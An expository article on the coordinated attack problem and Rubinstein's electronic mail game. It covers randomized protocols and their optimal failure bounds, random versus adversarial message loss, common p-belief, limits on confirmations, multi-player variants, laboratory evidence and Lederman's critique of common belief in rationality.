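In an exercise in Liang's notes, sending the messages by a different route changes the odds. Two spies each see whether the coast is clear at their own location. If it is, the spy's computer sends a message to a server at their home base. The server sends a message to each spy only after it has received messages from both computers. The spies' computers then send confirmations, and the exchange continues in the same way.

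Suppose a spy has already heard from the server at least once and then hears nothing more. If ε is small, there are four about equally likely explanations:

- Her own last message was lost.
- The other spy's last message was lost.
- The server's latest message to her was lost.
- The server's previous message to the other spy was lost.

The other spy is a message behind only in the last case. She gives this case a probability of about a quarter, whereas a player in the original game would give it just over a half. The argument for A therefore now works only if L is more than three times M. With M = 1 and L = 2, the spies can coordinate on B if ε is small enough.

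Grafenhofer and Kuhle study a version of the game in which each player also gets an imperfect glimpse of the other's count. A general might see from a distance that somebody has entered the other camp, or that his messenger has safely crossed the first valley. If the glimpses are accurate enough, then for every positive whole number n there are equilibria in which the players switch to B once the number of messages passes a threshold set by n.

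In one kind of equilibrium, player 1 bases her choice on her own count, and player 2 bases his mainly on his glimpse of hers. When her count is high enough, player 1 can rely on player 2 to choose B, because he is watching her screen and no longer needs her last message to know what she will do. She still can't be sure that the message arrived, but this no longer affects her choice. Always choosing A is still an equilibrium.

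Other changes do not prevent the failure. Morris (2000) shows in *Faulty Communication* that coordination still fails when the timing of the messages is more realistic, and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. It may fail even when the players can choose whether to send messages.

The same problem can arise even when no messages get lost. Morris and Shin replaced the processors R2 and D2, which had no shared clock and whose one message arrived either at once or a second later, with two generals, and made the two delays equally likely. Each general gains M for every second that both are attacking and loses L for every second that his division attacks alone. Suppose the second general plans to attack y seconds after receiving the message. When y seconds have passed since the first general sent it, he thinks there is only an even chance that the second has begun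 attacking. Because L is greater than M, he waits one more second and attacks y + 1 seconds after sending the message.

The second general makes the same calculation. If the first plans to attack x seconds after sending the message, the second waits until x seconds after receiving it, in case it arrived at once. Each plan is the best reply to the other only if x = y + 1 and y = x, which is impossible, so neither general ever attacks. Generals under orders could attack, the first on sending the message and the second on receiving it, and neither would fight alone for more than a second.

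## How rare can failure be made over a lossy channel?

Generals under orders share one aim and follow a fixed protocol, so neither has to wonder whether the other will back out. They therefore avoid the problem that players face in the electronic mail game. Their protocol can still fail, and how often it fails depends mostly on what determines which messages are lost.

The earlier plan of sending ten messengers with the same order failed only about once in a thousand nights because each messenger independently had a 50% chance of getting through. If the enemy can catch all ten whenever it likes, the plan can fail every night.

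### An enemy who chooses the losses

Computer scientists often treat the patterns in which messages may go missing as an opponent's available moves, and call this set a message adversary. They then judge a protocol by its worst case. In the version that George Varghese and Nancy Lynch studied in 1996, there are R rounds, and both generals send a message in every round. Each general starts the night either ready to attack or not, and they want a protocol that meets three requirements:

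1. If either general is not ready, neither attacks.
2. If both are ready and every message arrives, both attack.
3. Whatever the enemy does, the probability that one general attacks alone is at most δ.

Without coin tosses, δ can't be less than 1, because some pattern of losses always leads to a lone attack, and an enemy who knows the protocol can find that pattern in advance. Coin tosses help only if the enemy can't see the results. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* allows the enemy to see where messages are going, but not to read them.

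Varghese and Lynch's algorithm brings δ down to 1/R. For two generals, it works as follows:

1. At the start, A secretly picks a whole number from 1 to R, each equally likely. This number is the key, and A includes it in every message.
2. Each general keeps a count called an information level, which starts at 0. Every message reports the sender's current level and whether the sender is ready. A general who hears that the other has reached level n moves up to level n + 1, unless already there or higher.
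3. After round R, a general attacks if both are ready and the general's own level is at least as high as the key.

A general at level 1 or above has heard from the other, so it knows the key and whether both are ready. If every message arrives, both levels rise by one in each round and end at R. The key is at most R, so both generals attack if both are ready.

Even if some messages are lost, the two levels differ by at most one, because each general's level is at most one higher than the highest level the other has reported, and levels never fall. Two ready generals with equal levels therefore do the same thing, and generals with different levels do different things only if the key equals the higher level. The enemy controls the levels but must set them without knowing the key, so the probability of a lone attack is at most 1/R.

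Suppose R is 10 and both generals are ready. Every message arrives for six rounds, only A's message arrives in round 7, and the enemy blocks all later messages. B ends at level 7 and A at level 6. If the key is 6 or lower, which has probability 60%, both attack. If it is 7, B attacks alone, and if it is 8 or higher, neither attacks.

The enemy can get its 10% chance of a lone attack without such careful timing. If it stops any single message and lets the others through, the generals end up at levels 10 and 9, so they attack together unless the key is 10.

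An enemy who knew the key could make the algorithm fail every time by letting both generals reach one level below the key and then letting exactly one more message through. Almeida (2007), in *Distributed Consensus with Link Failures*, objects that the model leaves out an interceptor who can read messages as well as remove them. Encryption should address much of this objection, because both generals send a message in every round whatever the key is, so the traffic reveals nothing about the key.

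### What the levels count

Lynch later wrote that the algorithm depends on what the generals know about each other's knowledge. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, make this precise. A general at level 1 knows whether each of them is ready. A general at level 2 also knows that the other knows this. A general at level n knows that the two generals have mutual knowledge of order n − 1 about who is ready, but does not know that they have it to order n. Once both generals reach level n, they have mutual knowledge of order n.

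The key therefore sets the order of mutual knowledge required for an attack. If that order were fixed, the enemy could wait until one general had reached it and then cut the link. Because the key is random, the enemy has to guess the required order.

### Why no protocol can beat 1/R

Varghese and Lynch's algorithm achieves a δ of 1/R, but they proved only that no protocol could make δ smaller than 1/(R + 1). Few researchers worked on the problem afterwards, and the small gap between the two bounds stayed open for thirty years. In June 2026 Lehnherr and Rajsbaum closed it by raising the lower bound to 1/R, which shows that Varghese and Lynch's algorithm is optimal.

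Their proof uses two facts. A general who has received the same messages in two runs attacks with the same probability in both. In any one run, the two generals' probabilities of attacking can differ by at most δ, because a larger difference would push the probability of a lone attack above δ.

Here is the argument for two rounds, with both generals ready:

| Messages that arrive | A attacks with probability at most | B attacks with probability at most |
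|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| B's first | δ | 0 |
| Both first messages | δ | δ |
| Both first messages and B's second | 2δ | δ |
| All four | 2δ | 2δ |

A general who has heard nothing must hold back, because the other may not be ready. This gives both zeros in the first row and B's zero in the second. A's probability in the second row can be at most δ higher than B's, so it is at most δ. A has received the same message in the third row, so the same limit applies there. The same argument with the generals' roles swapped gives B's limit in the third row. The last two rows repeat these steps, starting from δ instead of zero.

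When all four messages arrive, both generals must attack with certainty, so 2δ must be at least 1. Each further round raises the limit by only δ, so Rδ must be at least 1 for R rounds.

The older proof allowed a general who had heard nothing to attack with probability up to δ. It therefore started from δ instead of zero, and reached a bound of 1/(R + 1). The correction matters most for very short exchanges. With a single round, the old bound allowed a protocol that failed only half the time, but the enemy can always force a lone attack by letting one message through.

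The same chain limits how often the generals can attack when the link fails early. If only the first n rounds get through, each general attacks with probability at most nδ. With δ = 0.001 and contact lost after ten rounds, each general can attack at most 1% of the time under any protocol. In the title of Varghese and Lynch's paper, *A Tradeoff Between Safety and Liveness for Randomized Coordinated Attack*, safety means never attacking alone and liveness means attacking at all.

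Adding more generals doesn't help, because the proof needs only two. Weakening the enemy can help a great deal. If the enemy must let at least one message through in every round, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum can prove a lower bound of only order 1/3ᴿ. When the enemy can silence the link completely, a chain of 2R small steps connects no deliveries to full delivery, as in the table. Without total silence, the chain roughly triples in length with each round, so each step can be far smaller. Varghese and Lynch's algorithm still works against this weaker enemy, though it may no longer be the best.

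### Losses that happen at random

Most messages are lost for reasons unrelated to the protocol, such as interference or a messenger getting lost. Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum (2025), in *Coordination Through Stochastic Channels*, study a channel that loses each message with probability ε, independently of the others. The players do not randomize, so the channel is the only source of randomness.

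Two players, Alice and Bob, each start with 0 or 1 and, after R rounds, choose any number from 0 to 1. The aim is to keep the expected distance between their choices small. With two players, there is always a protocol in which they choose only 0 or 1 that does as well as any other, and its expected distance is the probability that they disagree.

The task is looser than coordinated attack. If both players start with the same value, they must decide on it, but if their values differ, any decision is allowed, whereas in coordinated attack one unready general has to stop the attack. If Alice hears nothing, she must keep her own value in case Bob shares it. So if 1 means attacking, a ready player who hears nothing attacks, while a ready general in coordinated attack must hold back.

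Suppose Alice starts with 0, Bob starts with 1, and they have one round. Fraigniaud and colleagues find that one of two strategies is always best. In the first strategy, the players agree beforehand on a meeting point, say 0, and anyone who hears a value different from their own decides on 0. Alice decides on 0 whether or not she hears from Bob, so they disagree only if her message to him fails, which has probability ε.

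In the second strategy, each player adopts whatever value the other sends. They agree if exactly one message arrives. If both arrive, they swap values and still disagree, so the probability of disagreement is ε² + (1 − ε)². With 10% loss, this strategy is much worse than the meeting point, failing 82% of the time rather than 10%. With 90% loss it is better, because it still fails 82% of the time while the meeting point fails 90% of the time. The two strategies are equally good when ε is 1/2.

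No one-round protocol can do better than the better of these two. If neither message arrives, the players keep their own values and disagree. The other three possible runs form a chain:

- Only Alice's message arrives. She has heard nothing, so she decides on 0.
- Both messages arrive. Bob can't tell this run from the one above, and Alice can't tell it from the one below.
- Only Bob's message arrives. He has heard nothing, so he decides on 1.

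The decisions begin at 0 and end at 1, so the players must disagree in at least one of the three runs. But the protocol's designer can choose which one, and should choose the least likely. If messages usually arrive, that is a run where exactly one fails, with probability ε(1 − ε). Adding the probability of total silence, ε², gives ε.

With more rounds, the players start each round with their decision from the previous one. When delivery is at least as likely as loss, the probability of disagreement is at most εᴿ, and Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that no protocol can do better. Sending the same message R times works equally well in this case. With 10% loss, three rounds reduce the probability of disagreement to 0.001. If an enemy chooses which messages are lost, the players need 1,000 rounds to reach the same probability.

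Extra players are very useful on a random channel because they can relay messages, though they don't help against such an enemy. Suppose that in the first round, every player who starts with a 1 sends it to all the others. In the second round, every player who started with a 1 or has received one sends it to all the others. At the end, every player who started with a 1 or received one decides on 1. With 100 players, the chance that they fail to agree is below one in ten billion, even if half of all messages are lost.

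### Three rounds or a thousand

Alice and Bob have the easier task, but this explains very little of the gap between three rounds and a thousand. Suppose the generals use a simple rule for the strict version of coordinated attack. A general who is ready says so in every round, and attacks after hearing at least once that the other is ready too. If either general is unready, neither attacks. If both are ready, one attacks alone only when exactly one of them hears nothing in R rounds, which has probability 2εᴿ(1 − εᴿ). With 10% loss, this is about 0.002 after three rounds and about 0.0002 after four.

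The two protocols for the strict task can be compared directly. These are the probabilities of a lone attack after three rounds, when both generals are ready:

| Protocol | 10% random loss | Enemy chooses the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack after hearing "ready" at least once | 0.002 | 1 |
| Varghese and Lynch's random key | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The simple rule is useless against the enemy, who can defeat it by letting just one message through. But on the random channel, the random key fails about 75 times as often as the simple rule. If one general's message arrives in a round and the other's is lost, their levels stay unequal for the rest of the exchange, and each of the three keys is equally likely to be the one that separates them. With 10% loss, the levels become unequal in about 45% of exchanges.

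The rates differ so much because a protocol can confine its failures to unlikely runs only when losses are random. On either channel, there is a chain of runs between total silence and full delivery, and somewhere along it the generals must change from holding back to attacking. A lone attack is possible wherever they change. On a random channel, they can make the whole change at runs in which all R of a general's messages fail, and each extra round makes those runs ten times rarer if the loss rate is 10%. An enemy can bring about any run it likes, so choosing rare runs doesn't help. The best the generals can do is spread the change evenly over R places, and each extra round adds only one more. To cut the risk to one in a million, they would need about six rounds on this random channel and a million against the enemy.

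Almeida complains that the worst-case approach is far too pessimistic for natural losses, since it requires a protocol to work even if no message ever arrives. The table supports him, at least when losses are independent. Fraigniaud and colleagues cite arguments that independence is realistic for brief, unrelated faults in wireless networks, but it is not realistic for an outage that lasts all night. If every message from A to B fails on 1% of nights while B's messages still get through, A attacks alone on those nights under the simple rule, however many rounds there are.

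As a compromise, Almeida suggests assuming a limit on losses that holds in most cases, for example that 99% of the time a link fails at most f times in a row. Whenever the limit holds, sending every message f + 1 times guarantees that it arrives, so the generals can use an ordinary protocol with no coin tosses. They risk a lone attack only in the other 1% of cases, and extra rounds reduce that risk only if longer runs of failures are rarer.

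## How close to common knowledge is close enough for rational players?

A protocol that seldom fails is useful only if both parties follow it. Generals under orders will follow it, but the players of the electronic mail game decide for themselves what to do after the messages have gone out, so a protocol works for them only if it is an equilibrium.

A single message is enough for this. Take M = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.01 again, and switch off the confirmations. In state b, player 1's computer sends one message and the exchange is over. Suppose player 1 chooses B whenever the state is b, and player 2 chooses B if the message arrives. In state b, player 1 then expects

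0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97.

Choosing A would earn her 0, so she has no reason to change. If the message arrives, player 2 knows that the state is b and that player 1 is choosing B, so he gains 1 by choosing B too. If nothing arrives, the state is almost certainly a, and he chooses A.

With the confirmations switched back on, the same players on the same network choose A whatever their screens show, which earns them 0 in state b. Levels of knowledge can't explain the difference. Without confirmations, when the single message arrives, both players know that the state is b, but player 1 doesn't know that player 2 knows. They have mutual knowledge of order 1 only, yet they choose B. With confirmations, a player 1 who sees 17 on her screen shares mutual knowledge of order 32 or higher with player 2, yet she chooses A.

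### Belief with probability at least p

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, used common p-belief as another measure of closeness to common knowledge. A player p-believes an event if they give it a probability of at least p. The event is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on without end. Unlike mutual knowledge of order n, which requires certainty but stops after n levels, common p-belief requires a probability of only at least p at every level.

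A shorter test avoids the endless list. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief whenever a p-evident event happens in which everyone gives the fact a probability of at least p. The arrival of the single message is 0.99-evident, because when it happens player 2 is sure of it and player 1 is 99% sure. Both players then also know that the state is b, so state b is common 0.99-belief.

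How much belief the players need depends on the payoffs. In state b, B is worth choosing only if the probability q that the other player chooses B is at least L/(L + M), which is two-thirds here. Suppose each player chooses B exactly when state b is common ⅔-belief. Whenever that condition holds, each player thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that it also holds for the other player, who would then choose B. Following the rule is therefore in both players' interest.

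A long finite chain of knowledge can't support a rule like this. Suppose the players act once they have mutual knowledge of order 10. When they have exactly that much, one of them can't tell whether they have order 10 or only order 9, and with only order 9 the other would hold back. That player's decision depends on how likely they think each possibility is, which the order of knowledge doesn't determine.

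Morris and Shin state a general connection between common p-belief and equilibrium for games with finitely many players and actions. If each player would strictly lose by departing from an equilibrium when the payoffs are common knowledge, then for some p below 1 the same is true when the payoffs are only common p-belief.

*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) compares common p-belief, in which everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes the event, and so on, with a chain that follows one person at a time, in which player 1 p-believes that player 2 p-believes that player 1 p-believes the event, and so on. The two are equivalent when p is 1. They can differ when p is lower, because a player can be 90% sure of each of two things and only 80% sure of both. For any p below 1, however close, Morris constructs a case where the one-at-a-time chain almost always holds in full,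 yet the event is never common belief at any level above one half. Only the "everyone" version is a reliable guide to whether players can keep to an equilibrium.

### Why endless confirmations stay below one half

With automatic confirmations and no limit on their number, state b is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more. Morris and Shin prove this by finding how many messages must arrive for each level of belief:

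| Level of belief | Messages that must arrive |
|---|---|
| Both p-believe that the state is b | 1 |
| Both p-believe the line above | 2 |
| Both p-believe the line above | 3 |
| Both p-believe the line above | 4 |

Player 2 needs one message to believe that the state is b. If only that message arrives, player 1 gets no reply and assigns a probability of only 0.4975 to its having arrived. So she doesn't p-believe that player 2 believes the state is b, and the second level of belief requires a second message. If exactly two messages arrive, player 2 gets no reply to his confirmation and is in the same position, so the third level requires a third. Each further level requires one more message, and every exchange ends after finitely many, so some level always fails.

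A more reliable network doesn't help, because the probability, 0.4975 here, stays below one half however small the loss rate ε is. On the same network, a single unconfirmed message gives common 0.99-belief, while an unlimited exchange of messages gives less than common ½-belief.

The cut-off at one half also shows why Rubinstein had to assume that L is greater than M, since that is exactly when L/(L + M) is above one half.

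Morris gives an even starker example of how additional information can, oddly, undermine common belief. Two people know nothing about an event except that its probability is 99%, so it is common 0.99-belief between them. If each then receives some information, in the overlapping pattern of the e-mail game, the event is as likely as before but is no longer common p-belief for any p of one half or more. Common 0.99-belief would return if both could ignore what they had learned, but a player who has waited for a reply and not received one can't do that.

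### What each extra confirmation costs

A limit on the number of messages restores coordination. De Jaegher (2007), in *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game*, restates Rubinstein's result for exchanges with a fixed maximum number of messages. Provided player 1 chooses A in state a, the messages affect play in only one equilibrium, where each player chooses B only after receiving every message that could have reached them.

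The last permitted message differs from all the earlier ones because nobody can reply to it. Its sender hears nothing whether or not it arrives, so the silence is uninformative and the sender stays 99% sure that it did. After any earlier message, silence means that something has gone missing, and the sender's confidence falls to just under a half. With M = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.01, the players can expect the following in state b:

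| Most messages allowed | Chance that both choose B | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first confirmation protects player 1 from acting alone but moves that risk to player 2, who now sends the last message. The second confirmation moves the risk back to player 1 and leaves both players worse off than if they had stopped at one message. De Jaegher points out that the only efficient limits are one message and two messages, and that the players disagree about which is better.

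The table also makes the unlimited game look less strange. De Jaegher (2015), in *Beneficial Long Communication in the Multi-Player Electronic Mail Game*, notes that the players reach common (1 − ε)-belief under every limit, as long as all the messages arrive. A higher limit only makes this less likely, because losing any one message spoils the exchange. With no limit, a loss is certain, so the total failure in Rubinstein's game is the end of a steady decline in the chance that every message arrives.

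The economist John Geanakoplos concluded in 1992 that two parties need strict rules about when to stop confirming. His example was a military command followed by one acknowledgement and nothing more. Under a similar rule in contract law, a letter accepting an offer binds its sender as soon as it is posted. According to de Jaegher, the rule comes from a fear that the two sides would otherwise keep asking for acknowledgements and no contract would ever take effect.

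Confirmations can do less harm when they are less reliable. De Jaegher's 2015 paper mentions Dimitri's 2004 result that players can still coordinate if their messages get lost at different rates. Suppose player 1's messages fail 1% of the time and player 2's fail 3% of the time, with no limit on the number of messages. If player 1 gets no reply to her first message, she can be about 75% sure that the reply was lost. That is above the two-thirds she needs to choose B, so she can choose it without a reply, and player 2 can choose B after one message. They then both choose B 99% of the time in state b. If player 2's messages also failed only 1% of the time, they would never both choose B. When losses are rare, coordination is possible once one direction fails more than about L/M times as often as the other. Rubinstein's result therefore depends quite heavily on the two directions being about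 equally unreliable.

### When players decide whether to write

People don't automatically confirm every message they receive. In *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (2001), Binmore and Samuelson made messages voluntary and costly. They found several equilibria, including one where the players ignore messages and one where player 1 sends a single message and both act on it if it arrives.

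De Jaegher retells their game as a story about two game theorists, Rowena and Colin. Rowena learns that a good film is showing and would like to see it with Colin, but each would rather stay at home than go alone. Sending a message takes a little effort, as does watching for one, and they decide in advance how long to keep watching. If Rowena isn't going to watch for a reply, Colin has no reason to send one, so the exchange stops there. Their expectations therefore limit the exchange, whereas in an automatic system the designer would have to set the limit.

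But the players can also settle on expectations that make coordination harder. If the costs are small enough, there is an equilibrium for every possible length of exchange. If Colin will go only after receiving five messages, Rowena needs to know that he got them, so she waits for his confirmations, which justifies his waiting for hers. Letting the players choose whether to send messages makes good equilibria available but doesn't remove the bad ones, which may explain why Morris's *Faulty Communication* finds that coordination can still fail when sending is a choice.

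De Jaegher argues that the long exchanges survive only because each message proves that the previous one arrived. An "OK" doesn't prove this, since Colin can say it without having heard anything. If Rowena had sent nothing for him to confirm, she would notice. To deter him, she would have to stay at home and also reply as if he had fooled her, because without a reply he would know not to go. But replying would leave her worse off, so he has no reason to fear it. This rules out exchanges of five or more messages.

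A different argument rules out exchanges of three and four messages. Nobody who means to stay at home pays to send a message, so anyone who receives an unexpected "OK" should infer that its sender wants to go. A false "OK" then works as well as a true one, so there is no point in insisting on true ones. That leaves the two efficient exchanges, an invitation alone or an invitation with one confirmation.

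The argument seems sound for people, who do tend to treat a stray "OK" as enthusiasm. But de Jaegher applies it only to equilibria where messages matter, so it doesn't show that Rowena and Colin will start writing to each other. It also leaves out other ways of using messages, such as repeating an invitation until a confirmation comes, which de Jaegher notes may be even more efficient.

### More than two players

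Larger groups fail in the same way if the news passes through them in a single chain. In Morris's version, joint action needs a minimum number of people, and the news passes between randomly chosen gatherings, each smaller than that minimum. Either everyone at a gathering hears it or nobody does. If the gatherings continue without end, the group never acts. Peter Coles got the same result in 2009 for a game in which one informed player sends another round of confirmations only after hearing back from everyone else. But *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game* (Coles and Shorrer, 2012) found that players in a similar game can coordinate with only a few messages if losses tend to occur together.

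In De Jaegher's 2015 paper, each player may hear of the opportunity directly, everyone forwards every message to everyone else, and joint action succeeds only if all the players take part. With three players and a 1% chance of losing each message, all three hear the news in the first round 97% of the time. In a second round, whoever has heard it tells the other two. If the players act on any message, the chance that somebody is left out drops to about one in 100,000.

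The second round can also make joint action possible where it wasn't before. Suppose L is 100 times M, so that a player needs to be just over 99% sure that the others will act. After one round, a player who has heard the news is only 98% sure that both of the others have heard it. After two rounds, a player who has received at least one message is about 99.5% sure of this.

More rounds of messages don't always help, even with more than two players. De Jaegher finds that with three players and 30% message loss, two rounds work better than one or three. The extra routes a message can take help only players who are content to hear by one of them. If everyone insists on receiving every possible message, each new round makes joint action less likely, as it does with two players.

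In some networks, players can learn almost perfectly whether conditions are good and still be unable to rely on their neighbours. Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, study players who each receive one noisy signal about the conditions. Each player then sees the signals of everyone within r steps and chooses between a safe action and a risky one, which succeeds only if conditions are good and all immediate neighbours take it too. As in the e-mail game, the risky action is worth taking only if the player's confidence that it will succeed exceeds loss/(gain + loss).

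If the players stand in an endless line and the threshold is high enough, nobody ever takes the risky action, however large r is. On an endless two-dimensional grid with a large r, they can coordinate almost every time. Two neighbours on the line see the same signals except for one each. Neither can predict the signal that only the other sees, so a little doubt always remains and spreads along the line. On the grid, the number of signals that only one neighbour sees grows with r, and the average of many signals is easy to predict. Rospuskova and colleagues compare the line to the e-mail game, with distance in place of the number of messages.

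### One objective or several

Common p-belief matters only when players each look after their own interests. Generals following a commander's orders don't need it, because neither changes his plan when a reply fails to arrive. Morris and Shin conclude that coordination should usually be easier to achieve in computer protocols than among people in an economy, since processors follow their instructions. Computer scientists still study stronger conditions, partly because they often want a guarantee for the worst case as well as good average performance.

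When generals decide separately but share the loss from a lone attack, the threshold is lower. Holding back costs L whenever the other attacks, so a general should attack if

qM − (1 − q)L ≥ −qL,

that is, if q is at least L/(2L + M). With M = 1 and L = 2, the threshold falls from two-thirds to two-fifths. Endless confirmations provide 0.4975, which was too little before and is now enough.

One half is a dividing line for other message systems too. Kajii and Morris proved that if an event has probability 1 − δ and p is below one half, then the event is common p-belief with probability at least

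1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p),

however the players get their information, provided that they start from the same prior. With p = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, this gives the 97% found earlier for generals who share their losses. Above one half there is no such guarantee, and a bad enough message system can reduce the figure to zero.

These results all concern a choice between two actions. Morris and Shin show that common p-belief may not be enough, even with p very close to 1, when there is a continuous range of actions. In their example, two generals who are now at peace meet every week on a long main street in the first general's town. They want to meet at the outdoor bar at one end (point 0) when it is dry and at the restaurant at the other end (point 1) when it is wet. The first general sees the weather, and the second has a forecast that is right 99% of the time.

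Suppose the visitor goes to 0 on a dry forecast and to 1 on a wet one. The first general allows for the 1% chance of a wrong forecast by standing at 0.01 on a dry day and 0.99 on a wet day. The visitor then allows for the same chance of error and moves to about 0.02 or 0.98. Each adjustment shrinks the distance between the dry-day and wet-day meeting places by 2%, and the adjustments stop only when the two places coincide. In equilibrium, the generals meet at the same spot whatever the weather, even though the weather is always common 0.99-belief.

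Morris and Shin suggest that this may be why real conventions are so simple, and why no language has sentences that mean one thing on weekdays and another at weekends. But the example depends on the generals being able to compromise by a few yards. If they had to choose between the bar and the restaurant, a forecast that is right 99% of the time could be good enough.

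## Do people attack anyway, and are they wrong to?

People who play games like the electronic mail game don't behave as Rubinstein's proof predicts. Many choose the risky action after a handful of messages, and at first they often coordinate successfully. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) argues that the theory is wrong to assume that players share unlimited confidence in each other's rationality.

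### What people do in the laboratory

Lederman cites four works as evidence that people attack after finitely many messages, but only one of them involves an exchange of messages that can get lost.

In an experiment from Colin Camerer's book *Behavioral Game Theory* (2003), subjects played a variant of the e-mail game. According to Strzalecki's *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (2014), they coordinated at first, once they had received a certain number of messages. After several repetitions they needed more messages before they would attack, and eventually they could not coordinate at all.

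Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) studied a related game with no messages between players. Each subject chose between a safe option and a risky one that paid only if enough others chose it too. In some sessions everyone saw the same figure for how good conditions were, and in others each subject saw a different, slightly inaccurate figure. In both kinds of session, subjects tended to take the risk once their figure passed some threshold, and they took it somewhat more readily when the figure was public.

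Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) asked people to choose between working alone for a sure profit and working with a partner for a larger one that they would get only if the partner chose the same. No messages were lost here either, but the researchers varied what participants knew about each other's knowledge. More participants tried to work together when a loudspeaker had announced the opportunity than when each had only learned that the other knew about it.

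The fourth work, Kneeland (2016), in *Coordination under limited depth of reasoning*, offers a model to explain earlier experimental results.

This support is weaker than the list of citations suggests. Camerer's result is the most relevant, but it supports both sides, since the subjects defied the theory at first and ended up close to it. The loudspeaker result shows that people care whether something is public. Lederman replies that they may care about publicity in the ordinary sense, and that no experiment has isolated the effect of the endless hierarchy of knowledge. That reply seems fair, because people can keep track of only a few levels of "she knows that he knows".

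### A general who might be a fanatic

Lederman presents the coordinated attack problem as a conflict between three claims. The first is that rational generals will attack together only if they commonly believe that they will. (Common belief is common knowledge with "believes" in place of "knows".) The second is that messages can't give them this common belief. The third is that it can be rational to attack after a few messages. By "rational" Lederman means only that an action makes sense, and it would be odd to say that attacking after 17 messages doesn't make sense.

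Lederman accepts that some people may attack because they mistakenly think they have common belief. But a general could also attack without this confusion. Suppose the general on the north hill has just received a fourth message. North knows that South has received three, and admits that several higher levels of knowledge are missing. North still reasons that any sensible person would attack after three messages, so South will, and North should too. This argument relies on a prediction of what South will do, and it is a good argument if the prediction is right.

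Lederman therefore rejects the first claim, which depends on these premises:

1. A general attacks only if he believes that the other will attack.
2. A general who attacks believes that he is attacking.
3. Each general believes everything that follows logically from his other beliefs.
4. The generals commonly believe that all of this is true of both of them.

Suppose both generals attack. The first three premises imply that each believes both are attacking. The fourth implies that each believes the other meets the same conditions, so each believes that the other also believes both are attacking. This step can be repeated without end, so the generals have common belief that both are attacking.

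The fourth premise does most of the work. Lederman weakens it so that the generals have only finitely many levels of belief in each other's rationality, where being rational means meeting the first premise. The table shows a chain of situations in which the conclusion then fails:

| Situation | Who attacks | Who believes the other will attack | Who cannot tell this row from the next |
|---|---|---|---|
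| 1 | Both | Both | South |
| 2 | Both | Both | North |
| 3 | Both | Both | South |
| 4 | Both | South only | North |
| 5 | North | Neither | South |
| 6 | Neither | Neither | |

In situation 4, North is a fanatic, so North attacks despite being unable to rule out situation 5, where South stays in camp. In situation 3, both generals are rational. South can't tell whether North is rational or a fanatic, but North attacks either way, so South can safely attack too. In situation 1, both generals are rational, both believe that they both are, and both believe that they both believe it. They can attack together without common belief that they will. Adding more situations like 2 and 3 gives them any finite number of levels of belief in each other's rationality.

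Lederman imagines a more lifelike case in which the two generals have never met. Each thinks the other might be a fanatic who doesn't care about losing an army, or might suspect him of being one. They send assurances by messenger, such as "I will attack only if I believe that you will." In some versions of the story, both can rationally attack after one such message in each direction. They could not do so if they knew each other well enough to have common belief in each other's rationality.

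Lederman concedes that the generals can't rationally attack if we add common belief in rationality to the story, but does not think this revives the paradox. The intuition was that attacking could make sense for two people on two hills, and most people have no such common belief. Rationality doesn't require it either. A rational person can doubt the laws of physics, since they are not truths of logic, and can doubt the sanity of a stranger on another hill for the same reason. On this view, common belief in rationality is a simplification that makes models easier to solve, much as physicists treat a planet as a point.

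Lederman doesn't insist on dropping this particular assumption. Another candidate is the common belief that both generals combine their beliefs. A general might believe each of two things without believing that both are true, and that would also block the proof.

None of this weakens Halpern and Moses's theorem, which is about protocols that guarantee neither general ever attacks alone. In situation 5, North attacks alone, so the guarantee is not met.

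### A suspicion is enough

Lederman gives a similar model for the e-mail game, with M = 1, L = 2, a 10% chance of losing each message and equal chances of the two states. In this version, choosing B in state a always costs a player 2. Each player can be one of two types, and these are the types and what they believe:

| Type | Chooses B after sending | Thinks the other player is |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless player 1 | 1 message | Certainly eager |
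| Cautious player 1 | 2 messages | Eager (60%) or cautious (40%) |
| Eager player 2 | 1 message | Reckless (60%) or cautious (40%) |
| Cautious player 2 | 2 messages | Certainly cautious |

Only the reckless player 1 is irrational. After sending one message and getting no reply, she should expect to lose about 0.58 by choosing B, but she chooses it anyway. An eager player 2 who has sent one message puts the chance that player 1 will choose B at about 79%, mainly because she may be reckless, so he expects to gain about 0.37 by choosing B. A cautious player 1 who has sent two messages makes the same calculation about player 2.

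Now suppose that both players are in fact cautious. Both are rational, and each is certain that the other is rational, but player 1 thinks player 2 may suspect her of being reckless. This belief is enough for both to choose B in state b whenever the first three messages arrive, which happens about 73% of the time. With common certainty that they were both rational, they would never both choose B.

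The 60% figures are large, and a sceptic could say that the model works only because its players doubt each other so much. Takamiya and Tanaka (2006), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality in the electronic mail game*, examine how much doubt is needed. They keep Rubinstein's payoffs and assume it is common knowledge that player 1 chooses A in state a. Rational players can then both choose B only if their mutual knowledge of state b is of a higher order than their mutual knowledge of each other's rationality. The more they know about each other's rationality, the more messages they therefore need. After ten deliveries, for example, they have mutual knowledge of order 10 that the state is b, so they can both choose B only if their mutual knowledge of rationality is of order 9 at most.

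Giving up strict common belief in rationality makes coordination possible, but not necessarily likely. In Takamiya and Tanaka's counterexample, everyone knows that player 1 is rational, but there is a tiny chance that player 2 is irrational and always chooses B. Player 1 can't be certain that player 2 is rational, so the players lack even first-order mutual knowledge that both are rational. Yet two rational players still choose A at every message count, because the chance that player 2 is irrational is too small to justify the risk of choosing B.

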